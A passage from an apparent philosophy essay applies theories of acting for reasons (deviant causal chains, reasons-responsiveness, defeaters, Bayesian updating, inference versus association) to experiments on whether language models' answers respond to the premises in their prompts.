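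According to *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026), Ceron and colleagues in 2024 varied both the wording and the meaning of political statements from websites that help voters choose a party. They paraphrased each statement and also reversed it, either with an explicit negation or by substituting an opposite. A model with a settled view that agrees with a statement should agree with the paraphrase and disagree with the reversal. Larger models were more robust than smaller ones but were still susceptible, specifically to the reversals. Haller and colleagues found in the same year that some paraphrases of statements from the Political Compass Test, a popular questionnaire, turned a model's agreement into disagreement.

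Paraphrases of political statements are rarely perfect. "Cutting welfare" and "reducing benefits" describe the same policy, but they may suggest different motives, and such differences in phrasing also change how people answer surveys. A doubled space doesn't suggest anything about motives, so the science questions are cleaner evidence that wording alone can change an answer.

### Changing one word that matters

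A model that answers from memory may pass any number of rewording tests. Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested this possibility in *Small Edits, Big Consequences* with 50 programming problems from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. They altered the problems step by step and ran the models' programs against the tests for the *original* problems. A program that still passed after the problem's meaning changed suggested that the model had solved the familiar problem instead of the new one.

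One set of changes swapped a word such as "max" for its opposite. The six models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed the original tests in only 54% of cases, and Ismailov and Asanova count these failures as reactions to the change. In the other 46%, the models' programs still passed the original tests.

The 54% is probably too generous to the models. They failed between 8 and 15% of the problems before any change, and a program can fail because it is faulty, not because the model has understood the new task. The experimenters also made up to ten successive swaps on the same problem. The old solutions passed less often as the swaps accumulated, so an average over all the steps overstates the response to a single changed word. On the other hand, Claude Sonnet 4, one of the six tested models, made the swaps, and some of them may have left the original solution correct, in which case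 passing the old tests would not be an error.

The models also relied heavily on the function's name. When Ismailov and Asanova deleted most of the problem but kept a descriptive name, the programs still passed about 85% of the time. With a neutral name, the median pass rate fell to 65%. They say they deleted 90% of the text, but they also say that each of the ten steps removed 10% of the *remaining* words, which would leave about 35% of it. Either way, much of the answer seems to have come from the name and from whatever the models remembered about the problem.

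Reasoning models did no better. They passed the old tests after a swap at a rate 1.6 points higher than the other models, which was not a significant difference. Ismailov and Asanova also compared the models' explanations before and after the changes. More than half of the explanations that had changed a great deal came with a program that still passed the original tests. The researchers call this "narrative noise", because the explanation followed the new wording but the program did not follow any new task.

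Their main illustration is less convincing. The original problem asks how many segments a string has, where a segment is an unbroken run of non-space characters. The experimenters changed "characters" to "phonemes" and then to "morphemes", which are units of sound and of meaning, and all the models kept counting the pieces between spaces. Ismailov and Asanova take this as a failure to notice the new terms. But the number of pieces is the same whatever we call the things inside them, so the old program may have been a sensible answer to an odd question. The experiment depends on deciding correctly which changes of meaning should change the answer. It also lacks plain rewordings of the same problems for comparison, so it covers only half of the pattern that the proposed condition requires.

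### Reading propositions from inside the model

Behavioural tests describe how a model responds over many prompts but cannot show what produced a particular answer. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) proposes that researchers try to read a system's propositional attitudes from its internal workings. A propositional attitude combines a proposition, such as that it is hot outside, with an attitude towards it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true.

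Much current research identifies only which concepts are active in a model. One method trains a second network, a sparse auto-encoder, to re-express the model's internal state through a very large set of units, only a few of which are active at once. Many of these units correspond to recognisable things. One unit in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when researchers amplified it, the model kept talking about the bridge. Chalmers points out that we cannot learn from a list of active concepts what a system thinks about them. "Kill" and "humans" might both be active whether the system represents *Kill humans* or *Don't kill humans*. Even if we knew the whole proposition, we would not know whether the system has it as a goal, accepts it as true or merely supposes it for the sake of argument.

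A sentence about a patient's allergy and one about her brother's would activate many of the same concepts, so it would be more useful to know which person the model connects with the allergy than which concepts are active. Feng and colleagues (2024) made some progress on this problem. They trained one probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state, to recognise names and another to recognise countries. They then used a further probe to determine which name the model had bound to which country, which let them read off propositions such as *Greg lives in Italy*.

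Chalmers describes another experiment in which researchers tested whether a network used what it represented. They trained it to play the board game Othello and found that they could read the positions of the pieces from its internal states. They then changed the state that represented a black piece on one square so that it represented a white piece. The network began to make moves that suited a white piece there, which is much better evidence that its representation of the board guided its moves.

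Similar experiments have found representations that depend on particular words. Researchers edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and the model then recommended flying to Rome to see it. But when the prompt began "Rome has a tower called", the edited model did not supply the Eiffel Tower. Models also handled "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately. These experiments test whether an internal state has the same effect when the wording changes, and they show that it does so only in part.

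Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a continuous record of a system's most important attitudes. For a chess program, the record might list the goal of winning, the judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, and then the goal of making that move. He avoids the question of whether such a system has a mind by using a broad notion of attitude, on which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target. He expects the research to take decades.

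"Reason logging", the extension of the idea that bears most directly on deviant chains, would link an earlier attitude to a later one whenever the first played a substantial part in forming the second. Such a log would let us check whether a model that recommends a drug represents the patient as allergic to it, and whether that representation helped produce the recommendation. This would settle many cases in which a model might have misread a sentence or merely reacted to its words.

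But this kind of link is still causal. The climber's log would contain his wish to be rid of the weight, his belief that loosening his hold would do it, and a movement of his hands in which both played a substantial part. Marking the wish and belief as his reasons for the movement would be wrong, as Davidson's example shows. Chalmers also suggests recording the mechanisms behind each attitude, and such a record might include the nervousness, but we would still need to know why causation through nervousness is the wrong kind.

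### Content that acts without giving support

A premise's content can also affect the answer in the wrong way. Suppose a council asks a model which of two road junctions to repair first. The prompt says that a lorry killed a seven-year-old at the northern junction last winter, and describes her red scarf in the snow. The model recommends the northern junction and cites the accident. The accident is a reason to choose that junction, since it is some evidence that the junction is dangerous. Paraphrases that keep the scene equally vivid leave the recommendation unchanged. If the prompt instead says that the lorry narrowly missed the girl, the model chooses the southern junction.

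These answers fit the pattern of a premise acting through its content, but the model may also favour any option that comes with a distressing story. To test this, we could change the sentence so that the girl is killed at the same spot by a falling branch. That story is just as sad but gives almost no information about traffic. If the model still recommends the northern junction, either it is responding to the sentence's meaning but not to the part that supports the repair, or it wrongly believes that any death there is a reason to rebuild the junction. In the second case it has a bad reason, as Othello had.

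The climber creates a similar difficulty for Schlosser. A harmless wish would not have made him nervous, so the content of his wish does play a part in the chain. Schlosser's best defence is that the content explains the nervousness but not why his hands opened, since they would also have opened if a wish to cut the rope had horrified him. On this reading, the content has to explain the particular movement it makes sense of, so differences in what the agent wants must to some extent match differences in what he does.

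In the later *Taking Something as a Reason for Action*, Schlosser asks for more than causes with suitable contents. He distinguishes acts that a person's mental states explain and make rational from acts that the person performs for reasons of their own. Unconscious influences can cause an act, and occasionally even make it rational, although the person does not act in light of them. He thinks that the person must also take something as a reason. This need not involve deliberation, since someone who picks up an umbrella out of habit when they see thick clouds still takes the likely rain as their reason.

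That requirement excludes a hidden influence that the person would not recognise as a reason. It does not exclude every deviant chain, because a climber could take the weight as a reason to let go, however weak, and taking it as a reason could unnerve the climber and cause the slip, just as the wish did.

We could instead require a premise to change the answer because it supports the answer. That would rule out the model that responds to sad stories. We could test for this as in the sentence about the branch, by removing the support and keeping as much of the other content as possible. But "because it supports the answer" is very close to "in the right way", which Davidson could not spell out, and an experimenter can check it only for the kinds of support she thinks to vary.

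## Sensitivity to reasons and control over the answer

We can ask what the agent would have done if the reasons had changed, instead of what caused the act. A climber who loosens his grip to kill his partner could tighten it again if the partner shouted that he had found a foothold, but a climber whose grip loosens from nerves could not, however much he wanted to. Several accounts of acting for a reason build on this difference.

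### Guidance

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Harry Frankfurt argued that a movement is an action if the person guides it while it is happening, whatever caused it. His example is a driver whose car is coasting downhill, moved by gravity alone. The driver is satisfied with the car's speed and direction, so he never intervenes, but he is still guiding it because he is prepared to intervene and able to do so fairly effectively. The climber could not have stopped his hands from opening, so on this view he did not act.

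Di Nucci uses guidance to argue against causal theories altogether. The climber has no control over his hands, and the gunman who sets off a stampede has none over the pigs. Di Nucci thinks these cases trouble us because we take control to be necessary for action. If it is, the right mental causes are not sufficient for action. He admits that our intuitions alone don't prove this, because a causal theorist might explain them differently.

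One such attempt, by Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, requires the agent to follow a plan contained in the intention. The gunman planned to kill with a bullet to the chest, so death by stampede doesn't count. Di Nucci replies with a case that fits the plan. The bullet hits the victim's chest, a bulletproof vest stops it, and the impact knocks her onto a sharp knife. More detail in the plan could exclude this case, but then another can be constructed, until the plan is too detailed for anyone to have had in mind. In another of his examples, Ian shoots Jen and the bullet follows exactly the path he planned, but only because an invisible superhero takes control of it halfway. Di Nucci concludes that Ian did not kill her, because he did not control the bullet. This requirement is too strict, since no marksman can steer a bullet after firing it. Guidance is more convincing as an account of bodily movements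 than of their distant results.

Guidance also leaves out the agent's reason. The driver may be coasting to save petrol or to enjoy the quiet, and he guides the car equally well either way. Di Nucci accepts that guidance doesn't appeal directly to motives, and suggests that reasons may be facts rather than states of mind. But we would still need to know which facts the driver acted on, the question Davidson raised in 1963.

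A language model comes closest to guiding its answer when it is ready to correct that answer while reasoning towards it. A model that would change any recommendation that conflicted with the patient's allergy has some control over its answer, even when it has nothing to correct. But this readiness need not explain why the model first chose azithromycin, just as the driver's readiness to brake does not move the car. The order of the options may have caused that choice.

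### Acts that follow the intention in detail

In *Holistic Explanation* (1979), Christopher Peacocke proposed that for an act to be intentional, the features of what someone does must depend systematically on the features of what he intends. He called this relation differential explanation. A murderer who intends to open his hands slowly will open them slowly, and one who intends to let go with his left hand first will do that. If nerves loosen the climber's grip, his hands will open the same way whichever of these he had in mind.

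Peacocke saw a problem with this. A neurophysiologist could read the intentions of a patient whose nerves no longer reach his muscles, and stimulate the muscles to match. The movements would follow the patient's intentions in every detail, but they seem to be the neurophysiologist's doing. Peacocke therefore excluded chains that run through another person's intentions. John Bishop thought this too strict, because one person can help another to act. In *Natural Agency* (1989), he required the agent's intention to keep adjusting the movement throughout, and excluded only cases where the feedback for those adjustments goes to the helper.

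When a model chooses between two drugs, its answer contains little detail that could vary with the reasons for the choice. But the probability it gives each drug can vary by degrees, so an experimenter can check whether a drug's probability rises and falls with the strength of the evidence for it.

In "Prime Time (for the Basing Relation)" (2019), Errol Lord and Kurt Sylvan argue that a match between reason and response is not enough. A response is based on a consideration only if it manifests a competence to treat that consideration as a reason. The climber may have this competence, since on a calmer day he could weigh the danger and decide what to do. But his slip doesn't manifest it, just as a vase doesn't manifest its fragility when it melts in a furnace. The account gives the right result here, but it relies on "manifests" to exclude deviant chains. Lord and Sylvan can accept this, because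 they doubt that anyone can define the basing relation in terms of causation and some further conditions. It is a bigger problem for an experimenter, who can test whether a model has a competence much more easily than whether a particular answer manifested it.

### Weak reasons-responsiveness

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a related idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), as part of a theory of moral responsibility. They start from the mechanism that actually produced the act, such as deliberation or habit, and imagine it operating in other possible situations. The mechanism is weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least one of these situations, the person has a sufficient reason to do otherwise, recognises it, and does otherwise for that reason.

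If the climber's mechanism is his nervousness, it fails the test of sensitivity to reasons, because his hands open even though his partner's life is an excellent reason to hold on. But if the mechanism is his whole way of making decisions, including his tendency to panic, it probably passes, since he might have kept calm had his own son been on the rope. The test gives the right verdict only if we separate his nervousness from the rest of his decision-making, which comes close to identifying the deviant link in advance.

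In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) writes that current language models "arguably" already display some reasons-responsiveness. She points out that they work out subgoals for complex requests and have to balance being helpful, honest and harmless when these requirements conflict. She argues that no fixed procedure could handle such cases unless the model could track what people want and why.

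She argues for this but does not measure anything. Her conclusion is plausible partly because weak responsiveness is easy to achieve. A clerk who approves every loan, however hopeless, is weakly responsive even if the only applicant he would refuse is one who had once robbed him. Fischer and Ravizza required more for responsibility, including an understandable pattern in the reasons that the mechanism recognises. Even Model A, which reacts to the words "allergic" and "penicillin", stops favouring azithromycin when the sentence about the allergy is removed. It fails the condition only if it does not *recognise* a reason to change its answer, and we can't tell whether it does just by seeing the answer change.

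### Cancelling the support

If a consideration guides a model's answer, it should stop doing so when the model learns that the consideration doesn't support the answer in this case. The philosopher John Pollock called such information an undercutting defeater. For example, a wall's looking red is a reason to think that it is red, until we learn that red lamps are shining on it. The lamps cancel this evidence without suggesting that the wall is another colour. A rebutting defeater, such as a painter's statement that the wall is white, supports the opposite conclusion.

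To run this test on the antibiotic question, we keep the sentence about the patient's allergy and add "A clerk copied this entry from another patient's file." If the model was relying on the allergy, its probability for azithromycin should fall from 0.90 to about 0.20, the level without the premise. We also need a similarly worded control that leaves the allergy entry credible, such as "A clerk copied this entry from the patient's old file", which should keep the probability near 0.90. Model A would stay near 0.90 both times. A rebutting defeater, such as a statement that azithromycin could disturb the patient's heart rhythm, would be less informative because the model might choose a third drug while still giving the allergy its full weight.

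The climber example shows that passing this test is not enough. Suppose the climber becomes nervous and loses his grip whenever he wants to be rid of the weight and believes that letting go will do it. If he learns that the rope is tied to his own harness, he gives up the belief, so he doesn't become nervous and he keeps his grip. The defeater removes a belief at the start of the chain, so the test can't reveal a fault in a later step. The version of Model B in which alarm at the allergy favours the last option would pass for the same reason.

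Recent experiments come close to this test but don't quite run it. *DERELAB* (2026) generates conversations in which new information defeats a default assumption, and checks at every turn whether the model has withdrawn its conclusion. No model did well in all conditions, and accuracy fell as the problems became more complex. However, many defaults are defeated by a more specific fact that supports the opposite conclusion. For example, learning that Tweety is a penguin is evidence that he doesn't fly, so it rebuts the default conclusion that he flies rather than just removing the support for it.

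*ArgGYM* (2026) includes a task in which the model must identify whether an attack on an argument targets a premise, the step from premise to conclusion, or the conclusion itself. An attack on the step is an undercutter. But a model could classify every attack correctly while a cancelled premise still influenced its own answers.

*Lost with a Map* (2026) measures influence. In its dialogues, one statement gives a value and a later one may replace it, as when someone moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday. The experimenters hid the first statement from the model and recorded how far support for the old value fell. On their scale, it fell by an average of 14.66 when the value was still current and 6.31 when a later statement had replaced it. Hiding random passages of the same length had almost no effect. All eight models were therefore sensitive to whether the information was out of date,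 though the old statement kept some influence. We should expect some effect even in a perfect reasoner, because the old value appeared only in the hidden statement. The test also differs from undercutting, because the meeting really was scheduled for Tuesday until someone moved it.

### Grading the support

A second test varies how strongly the premise supports the answer. Bayes' rule gives the correct size of the change:

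odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the patient has a 50% chance of being allergic to penicillin and tests positive on a skin test. According to the prompt, the test is positive for 80% of allergic people, and we vary how often it is positive for everyone else. The last column shows an invented model whose answer changes at the mere mention of a positive test.

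| Positive results among people without the allergy | Likelihood ratio | Correct shift in log-odds | Correct probability of allergy | Model moved by mere mention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 2 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.39 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 8 | 2.08 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). Multiplying the odds by a factor adds the logarithm of that factor to the log-odds, so each correct shift is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. The model in the last column always shifts by 1.39, which is correct in the middle row, so an experimenter who tested only that row would think the model perfectly rational.

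In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) came closest to this test. They gave three small reasoning models four-option questions with an added cue, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (X)", sometimes replacing the professor with a friend or a dog. The professor influenced the models more than the friend did, but the friend and the dog had nearly the same effect. In one chain of thought, Qwen 3.5-2B wrote "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

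For each source, the average shift in log-odds was about the same whether the model had previously given the suggested answer a probability of 0.1 or 0.9. Bayes' rule predicts this, because the correct shift depends on the evidence and not on the starting probability. The similar shifts therefore don't show that the model was responding merely to the mention of the answer. An equal shift for evidence of different strengths would be a fault.

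In a further experiment on two of the models, the prompt attributed the cue to a predictor with a stated accuracy r. If the predictor's errors fall equally on the three wrong options, the cue should shift the suggested answer's log-odds by ln(3r / (1 − r)). An accuracy of 40% gives a likelihood ratio of 2, and 25% gives no shift because the predictor is only guessing. At 0%, the suggested answer must be wrong. Yet both models gave the suggested answer substantially higher log-odds at 25% and even at 0%. The cue "the answer is not (X)" did make X less likely, which shows at least some sensitivity to meaning.

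People who mention an answer often believe it themselves, even if they attribute it to a dog, but that does not justify the models' behaviour when the prompt states that the predictor is never right. The result comes from two very small models, though, and the largest current ones may do better.

Other experiments suggest that models often get the direction right and the amount wrong. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a sentence that strengthened or weakened a conclusion and asked for the conclusion's probability before and after. For all 15 combinations of model and settings, the probability moved in the right direction on average, by 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. Introducing the sentence with "Someone said that" reduced the shift in 13 of them, by 2.0 to 8.9 points, which is reasonable for hearsay. It also made some models more likely to shift in the wrong direction. The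 human annotators recorded only the direction, so Jhang does not say which shifts were too large or too small.

Models differ in how much they shift in response to many pieces of scientific evidence. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), sixteen pieces of evidence moved a version of Qwen3 towards the truth by 4.37 decibels and Claude Opus 5 by 1.39, multiplying the odds by about 2.7 and 1.4. Whether the smaller shift is a fault depends on how strong the evidence was.

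Imran and colleagues proposed a general measure in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025). They correlate the shift in belief that a model's own likelihoods imply with the shift the model actually makes. According to Jhang, this correlation rises steeply with model size. The correlation is a good test for mere mention, because a model that always shifts by the same amount would score about zero. But a model that always moved half as far as it should would get a perfect score, and so would one that consistently followed badly wrong likelihoods.

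The second problem seems to matter in practice. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026), the size of models' updates correlated only weakly with the reliability of the source (0.03), and slightly more with its popularity (0.07). When the experimenters asked each model to rate the source first, the updates correlated at 0.46 with the model's own ratings. The weak correlation with reliability was therefore partly due to the models misjudging the sources. A model that updates because it trusts an unreliable source has a bad reason for the update, but the causal chain need not be deviant.

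### One answer and many cases

Both tests describe how a model behaves over a range of prompts, but our question is about a single answer. Suppose a doctor who nearly always weighs allergies properly prescribes azithromycin because it was the last drug she read about, and it is the right choice given her patient's allergy. Her record shows that she can respond to allergies and probably usually does, but the allergy was not her reason for this prescription.

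Language models can recognize that a suggested answer is wrong and still adopt it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, suggested answers to twelve models and measured separately whether a model could judge the suggestion and whether it would adopt it. In one example, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct result is 127. On puzzles that ask for a set of true and false values meeting several conditions, models adopted 93 to 100% of the wrong suggestions that they had correctly rejected when asked to check them.

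Kawada and Kellis could read a Llama model's verdict on a suggestion from its internal state, but changing the state in the corresponding direction left the model's decision almost unaffected. The ability to recognise a bad answer therefore had almost no influence on the choice of answer. The same intervention did change the decisions of a Gemma model. In any test that asks a model whether a defeater cancels a premise, the model may likewise judge correctly without using that judgement when it answers, so the experimenter has to check whether the defeater changes the answer itself.

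Kawada and Kellis also found that models gave too little weight to their own earlier leanings. Bayes' rule adds the effect of the evidence to the full prior log-odds, but in arithmetic problems the models kept only 0.20 to 0.65 of that prior. With a weight of 0.4, a model that favoured its own answer by 9 to 1 would behave as if it had started at about 2.4 to 1. Guo and colleagues found weights of about 0.9 to 1.1, so the loss may depend on the models, the task or the method of measurement. The weight has no effect when the model starts from even odds, as in the skin-test example, because the prior log-odds are then zero.

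Fischer and Ravizza could reply that their condition does concern the single case, because it holds fixed the mechanism that actually operated. On the tired afternoon, that mechanism was the doctor's memory of the last drug, which would have produced the same prescription for a patient without the allergy. Whether the actual mechanism would respond to different reasons is the right question, but it is hard to answer for a model, because changing the prompt may also change which internal route produces the answer. If a model recalls a memorised answer to one wording and works out the answer to another, we would wrongly attribute the sensitivity of its reasoning to its recall.

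An answer can also have the right reason without being sensitive to it. David Heering adapts an example of Frankfurt's in which Niklaas leaves his partner because he loves someone else. A rival has secretly put a chip in Niklaas's brain that would have made him leave anyway, but it never has to act. Niklaas would have left whatever his reasons, but he still left because he loved someone else. Similarly, a hospital might run software that replaces any recommendation of amoxicillin with azithromycin. If the model recommends azithromycin because of the patient's allergy, the software does nothing. The patient would have received the same advice without the allergy, but the allergy is still the reason for it.

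### One undivided explanation

Heering (2020), in *Actual Control*, takes such cases to show that whether an act responds to a reason depends on what explains the act, not on what would have happened in other situations. On this view, which Heering calls explanationism, an act is a response to a reason if the reason explains it in a way that doesn't break up into separate, independent explanations.

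*Explanationism about Freedom and Orthonomy* develops the idea, starting from coincidences. If a pancake happens to look like Elvis Presley, the way the batter fell explains the pancake's shape, and his parents' genes explain the shape of his head. Together these explain why both have that shape, but nothing explains why they match. If Amber has Greta Garbo's hairstyle because she admires Garbo and copied it, that explains why their hairstyles match.

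Heering thinks deviance is a coincidence of the first kind, in which the same fact happens to appear in both explanations. The climber's wish to be rid of the weight helps explain why letting go would make sense for him. It also explains why his hands opened, because it made him nervous. But nothing explains why what he did was also what made sense. Similarly, the patient's allergy explains why azithromycin is the better drug, and the words "allergic" and "penicillin" explain why Model A recommended it. Even together, these explanations don't tell us why the model's answer was the one the allergy supports.

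Heering argues that neither causes nor counterfactuals can determine whether someone acted for a particular reason. In one of his examples, Roland is very bad at judging reasons, but he has a device that tells him what his sensible friend Daniele would do, and he always does it. Whenever the reasons change, Daniele's decision changes and Roland's follows, so Roland would pass both the defeater test and the graded-evidence test. Yet only Daniele leaves his partner because he loves someone else. Roland leaves because Daniele would, which is a good reason but a different one. A model that copied its answers from a better model would be in Roland's position.

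The argument against causal theories is weaker. David belongs to a cult whose god commands people to leave their partners if they love someone else, and he obeys. Adina belongs to the same cult, but leaves because she sees that staying would be unfair to her partner. Heering says that the same fact, loving someone else, causes both acts, although only Adina responds to it as a reason. But he concedes that the two may differ in the process that leads from the fact to the act, and a causal theorist could look for the difference there. Heering replies that the causal theorist must then say which processes are the right ones.

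He faces the same demand. He says that whether an explanation counts as unified depends on what we want to know. If Amber and Garbo had both copied the same hairdresser, that would explain the match for some purposes and not for others. For reasons and acts, he sets the strictest standard, under which there must be no context where we can explain the two independently. This seems to exclude mixed cases like Model C, which responded to both the patient's allergy and the wording of the premise. A looser standard would include Model C, but we would then have to say how much independence is too much.

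Explanationism does let us look for deviance in a single answer, by comparing what explains the answer with what explains its correctness. For the version of Model B that reacts with alarm, a full explanation of the answer has to mention that azithromycin came last in the question. The order of the drugs has nothing to do with why azithromycin is right for this patient, so the answer and its correctness have separate explanations. An irrelevant factor in the explanation isn't always a sign of deviance, though. The juror's seat near the witness only gave her access to the alibi, whereas the order of the drugs determined which one the model chose.

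Experimenters still need tests because they can't directly observe which explanation is correct. On Heering's view, the results are evidence about why the model gave its answer, but passing the tests doesn't make a consideration the model's reason. Experimenters would also have to find something in the model through which a premise's support for the answer could itself affect the answer. An example is the step that Paul Boghossian requires in every inference, where the thinker takes the premises to support the conclusion.

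## Inferring from a premise and merely associating with it

One belief can cause another without the believer inferring the second from the first. Boghossian (2014), in *What is inference?*, takes an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man sees Aline, and his belief that he sees her makes him drop his coffee. The coffee stains his shirt, and he comes to believe that it is stained. The first belief helped cause the second, but he did not infer the stain from Aline's presence.

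Ruling out intermediate causes, such as the coffee, isn't enough to distinguish inference from association. Boghossian also describes a habitual depressive who, whenever he judges that he is having fun, goes straight on to judge that there is so much suffering in the world. The first judgement directly causes the second, but he isn't inferring one from the other.

### The taking condition

Boghossian thinks the missing element is the thinker's own view of how the two thoughts are related. Under his taking condition, adapted from Gottlob Frege, a thinker infers only if they take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. The condition fits the idea that reasoning is something people do to find out what their beliefs support. It also explains why nobody seems able to infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows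 from them, but an ordinary person who hasn't been through the proof cannot take it to follow.

The condition excludes both of his examples. The man with the coffee doesn't take Aline's presence as evidence of a stain, and the depressive doesn't take his own enjoyment as evidence of suffering. It would also exclude Model A if that model merely reacts to the words "allergic" and "penicillin", because it wouldn't be treating the allergy as support for azithromycin.

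But the words "because of that" still allow deviant causes, just as taking the weight as a reason to let go could unnerve the climber so much that he loosens his grip. A juror might see that an alibi clears the defendant and feel so relieved that he believes the next thing anyone tells him, which happens to be the defence lawyer's remark that her client is innocent. Boghossian concedes in a footnote that the taking still has to cause the conclusion "in the right way". His condition rules out cases in which the thinker doesn't take the premise to support the conclusion, but when the thinker does, Davidson's problem recurs between that taking and the conclusion.

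### The tortoise's regress

What is it to take premises to support a conclusion? The obvious answer is that the thinker believes that they do. In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a dialogue between Achilles and a tortoise that shows why this belief cannot be one more premise. Adapted to the allergic patient, their argument goes like this:

1. The patient is allergic to penicillin.
2. If she is allergic to penicillin, she should not take amoxicillin.
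3. So she should not take amoxicillin.

The tortoise accepts 1 and 2 but asks why he must accept 3. Achilles answers that if 1 and 2 are true, 3 must be true. The tortoise accepts that too, adds it to his premises, and again asks why he must accept 3. Achilles needs another conditional each time, and the tortoise never has to draw the conclusion.

We could treat the linking belief as part of the background rather than as a premise. Boghossian replies that a background belief is one that plays a part in the inference although the conclusion is not based on it. The account would then be circular, because it would use basing to explain inference, which was supposed to explain basing. The linking belief may also be too sophisticated for many reasoners. A child playing hide-and-seek can work out that his friend would not have left her bicycle against the tree she is hiding behind, though he may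 have no views about premises and conclusions.

Boghossian also rejects the suggestion that people take a premise as support simply by being ready to cite it if asked. A reason must already have had an effect, and what they would say later cannot produce that effect.

Explaining inference as rule-following looks more promising, but it may be circular. Someone whose policy is to answer emails at once treats the arrival of an email as a reason to reply, and a reasoner might likewise treat premises as support by following a rule of inference. But on the natural picture of rule-following, the person knows the rule, notices that an email has arrived and infers that she must reply. If inferring requires following a rule and following a rule requires inferring, nobody could ever start doing either.

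Four years later, in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, Boghossian (2018) had come to think these regresses have solutions. On his account, people take premises to support a conclusion by intuition, when it strikes them that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. This taking can then control what they conclude without any further inference. He compares this to a tennis player's intention to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left, which controls his stroke without his working anything out. The comparison helps answer the tortoise's regress but doesn't rule out deviance, because the same intention could make a nervous player's arm jerk into something that looks like a backhand.

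Several philosophers would give up the condition. Wright (2012) thinks the regress shows that we should. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, argues that takings cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge that people ordinarily gain by inference, and that we can understand inference without them. *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014) proposes a different test for theories of inference, which is whether they can explain why it is absurd to say "It rained, so the streets are wet, but the rain is no reason to think so." The test is modeled on G. E. Moore's observation that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe it." The depressive, by contrast, can say without absurdity that his enjoyment is no evidence of suffering.

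Boghossian does not think that machines infer in the sense that matters to epistemologists, because inferring is an act for which we can hold the thinker responsible, and we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning. This may be a good reason not to call what language models do "inference", but it doesn't show that the allergy affects the answers of Model A and Model B in the same way.

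### Rules built into the architecture

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) look for an account of inference that also covers quick and unconscious inferences. In one experiment they describe, people read a sentence of the form "if p, then q" and then saw p for a twentieth of a second, hidden between other images. This made them quicker to process q, but seeing q in the same way did not help them process p. An association between p and q would probably have helped in both directions, whereas p does not follow from "if p, then q" and q.

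On their account, a move from one thought to another is an inference if it meets three conditions:

1. Both thoughts have parts arranged in a structure, as a sentence does and a picture does not.
2. The architecture of the mind contains a rule such that the first thought fits the rule's "if" part, and the second fits its "then" part, because of how they are structured.
3. No intervening factor is responsible for the move.

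The rules concern only the form of the thoughts. A mind with the right rule goes from "if F, then G" and "F" to "G", whether F is about rain or about allergies. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule or believe it, so the tortoise has no further premise to add. A mind has the rule as long as it would make every inference the rule describes if nothing interfered. It could therefore have the rule even if it seldom makes those inferences, because something nearly always interferes.

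The third condition is the one that bears on deviant chains. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum imagine someone who usually reasons well but, after a blow to the head, goes from two ordinary premises to "Bob Dylan is Jesus". They count as interference any interruption of normal functioning by another mental system or by something at a lower level, such as a brain injury. The juror's giddiness would probably qualify, and so would Model B's alarm if it came from a separate system. But "normal functioning" now has much the same role that "in the right way" had for Davidson. If the model were built so that any thought of danger led to the last option, alarm would be part of its normal functioning and would not count as interference. The second condition can still exclude this case, since a rule about danger depends on what a thought is about and not on its form.

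The second condition is strict. On this view, someone who goes from "the apple is red" to "the apple is coloured" has made an inference only if she also uses the thought that red things are coloured. Otherwise she has made an associative transition, which means she moved from one representation to another because of a stored link between them, not because one supports the other. By the same standard, an experienced doctor who goes straight from "allergic to penicillin" to "not amoxicillin" may only be associating. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum accept consequences of this kind, and say that repeated inferences can turn into associations that still feel like inferences.

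Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also make room for a version of taking. They call a transition rich if the thinker would also endorse the step, by thinking "F, therefore G", and bare if she would not, and they count both as inferences. For example, a logician who has convinced herself that the rule above is invalid may still follow it, because it is built into her mind, and her transitions are then bare.

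### A lioness and a giraffe

According to *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026), the philosopher Cameron Buckner sees inference as a refined form of association, in which a thinker judges that the present case is similar to earlier ones. He doesn't accept a sharp division between the two.

His example is a group of lions that has learned it is safe to attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, which can kick them. A lioness from this group treats a giraffe as a sign of danger in one place and of food in another. If the sand is slightly too thin, the giraffe will kick her in the head. Gottlieb and colleagues say that she has then still made an inference, though a bad one.

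If Buckner is right, a model's answer can be more or less inferential. Model A is like a lioness who reacts to every giraffe in the same way, wherever it is standing. Model B responds to "allergic" and "penicillin" differently when they describe the patient than when they describe her brother, so it is the better candidate for inference, even if it follows no logical rule. The alarmed version is harder for this view to place. It may be very flexible in judging whether the patient is allergic, yet that judgement may lead it to a drug because of the drug's place in the list of options.

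### Stoljar and Zhang's argument

Perhaps a language model neither infers nor associates because it does not think. In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that thinkers are by nature rational, but that ChatGPT, if it thinks, is not rational, because it does not respond correctly to its evidence. They conclude that ChatGPT does not think.

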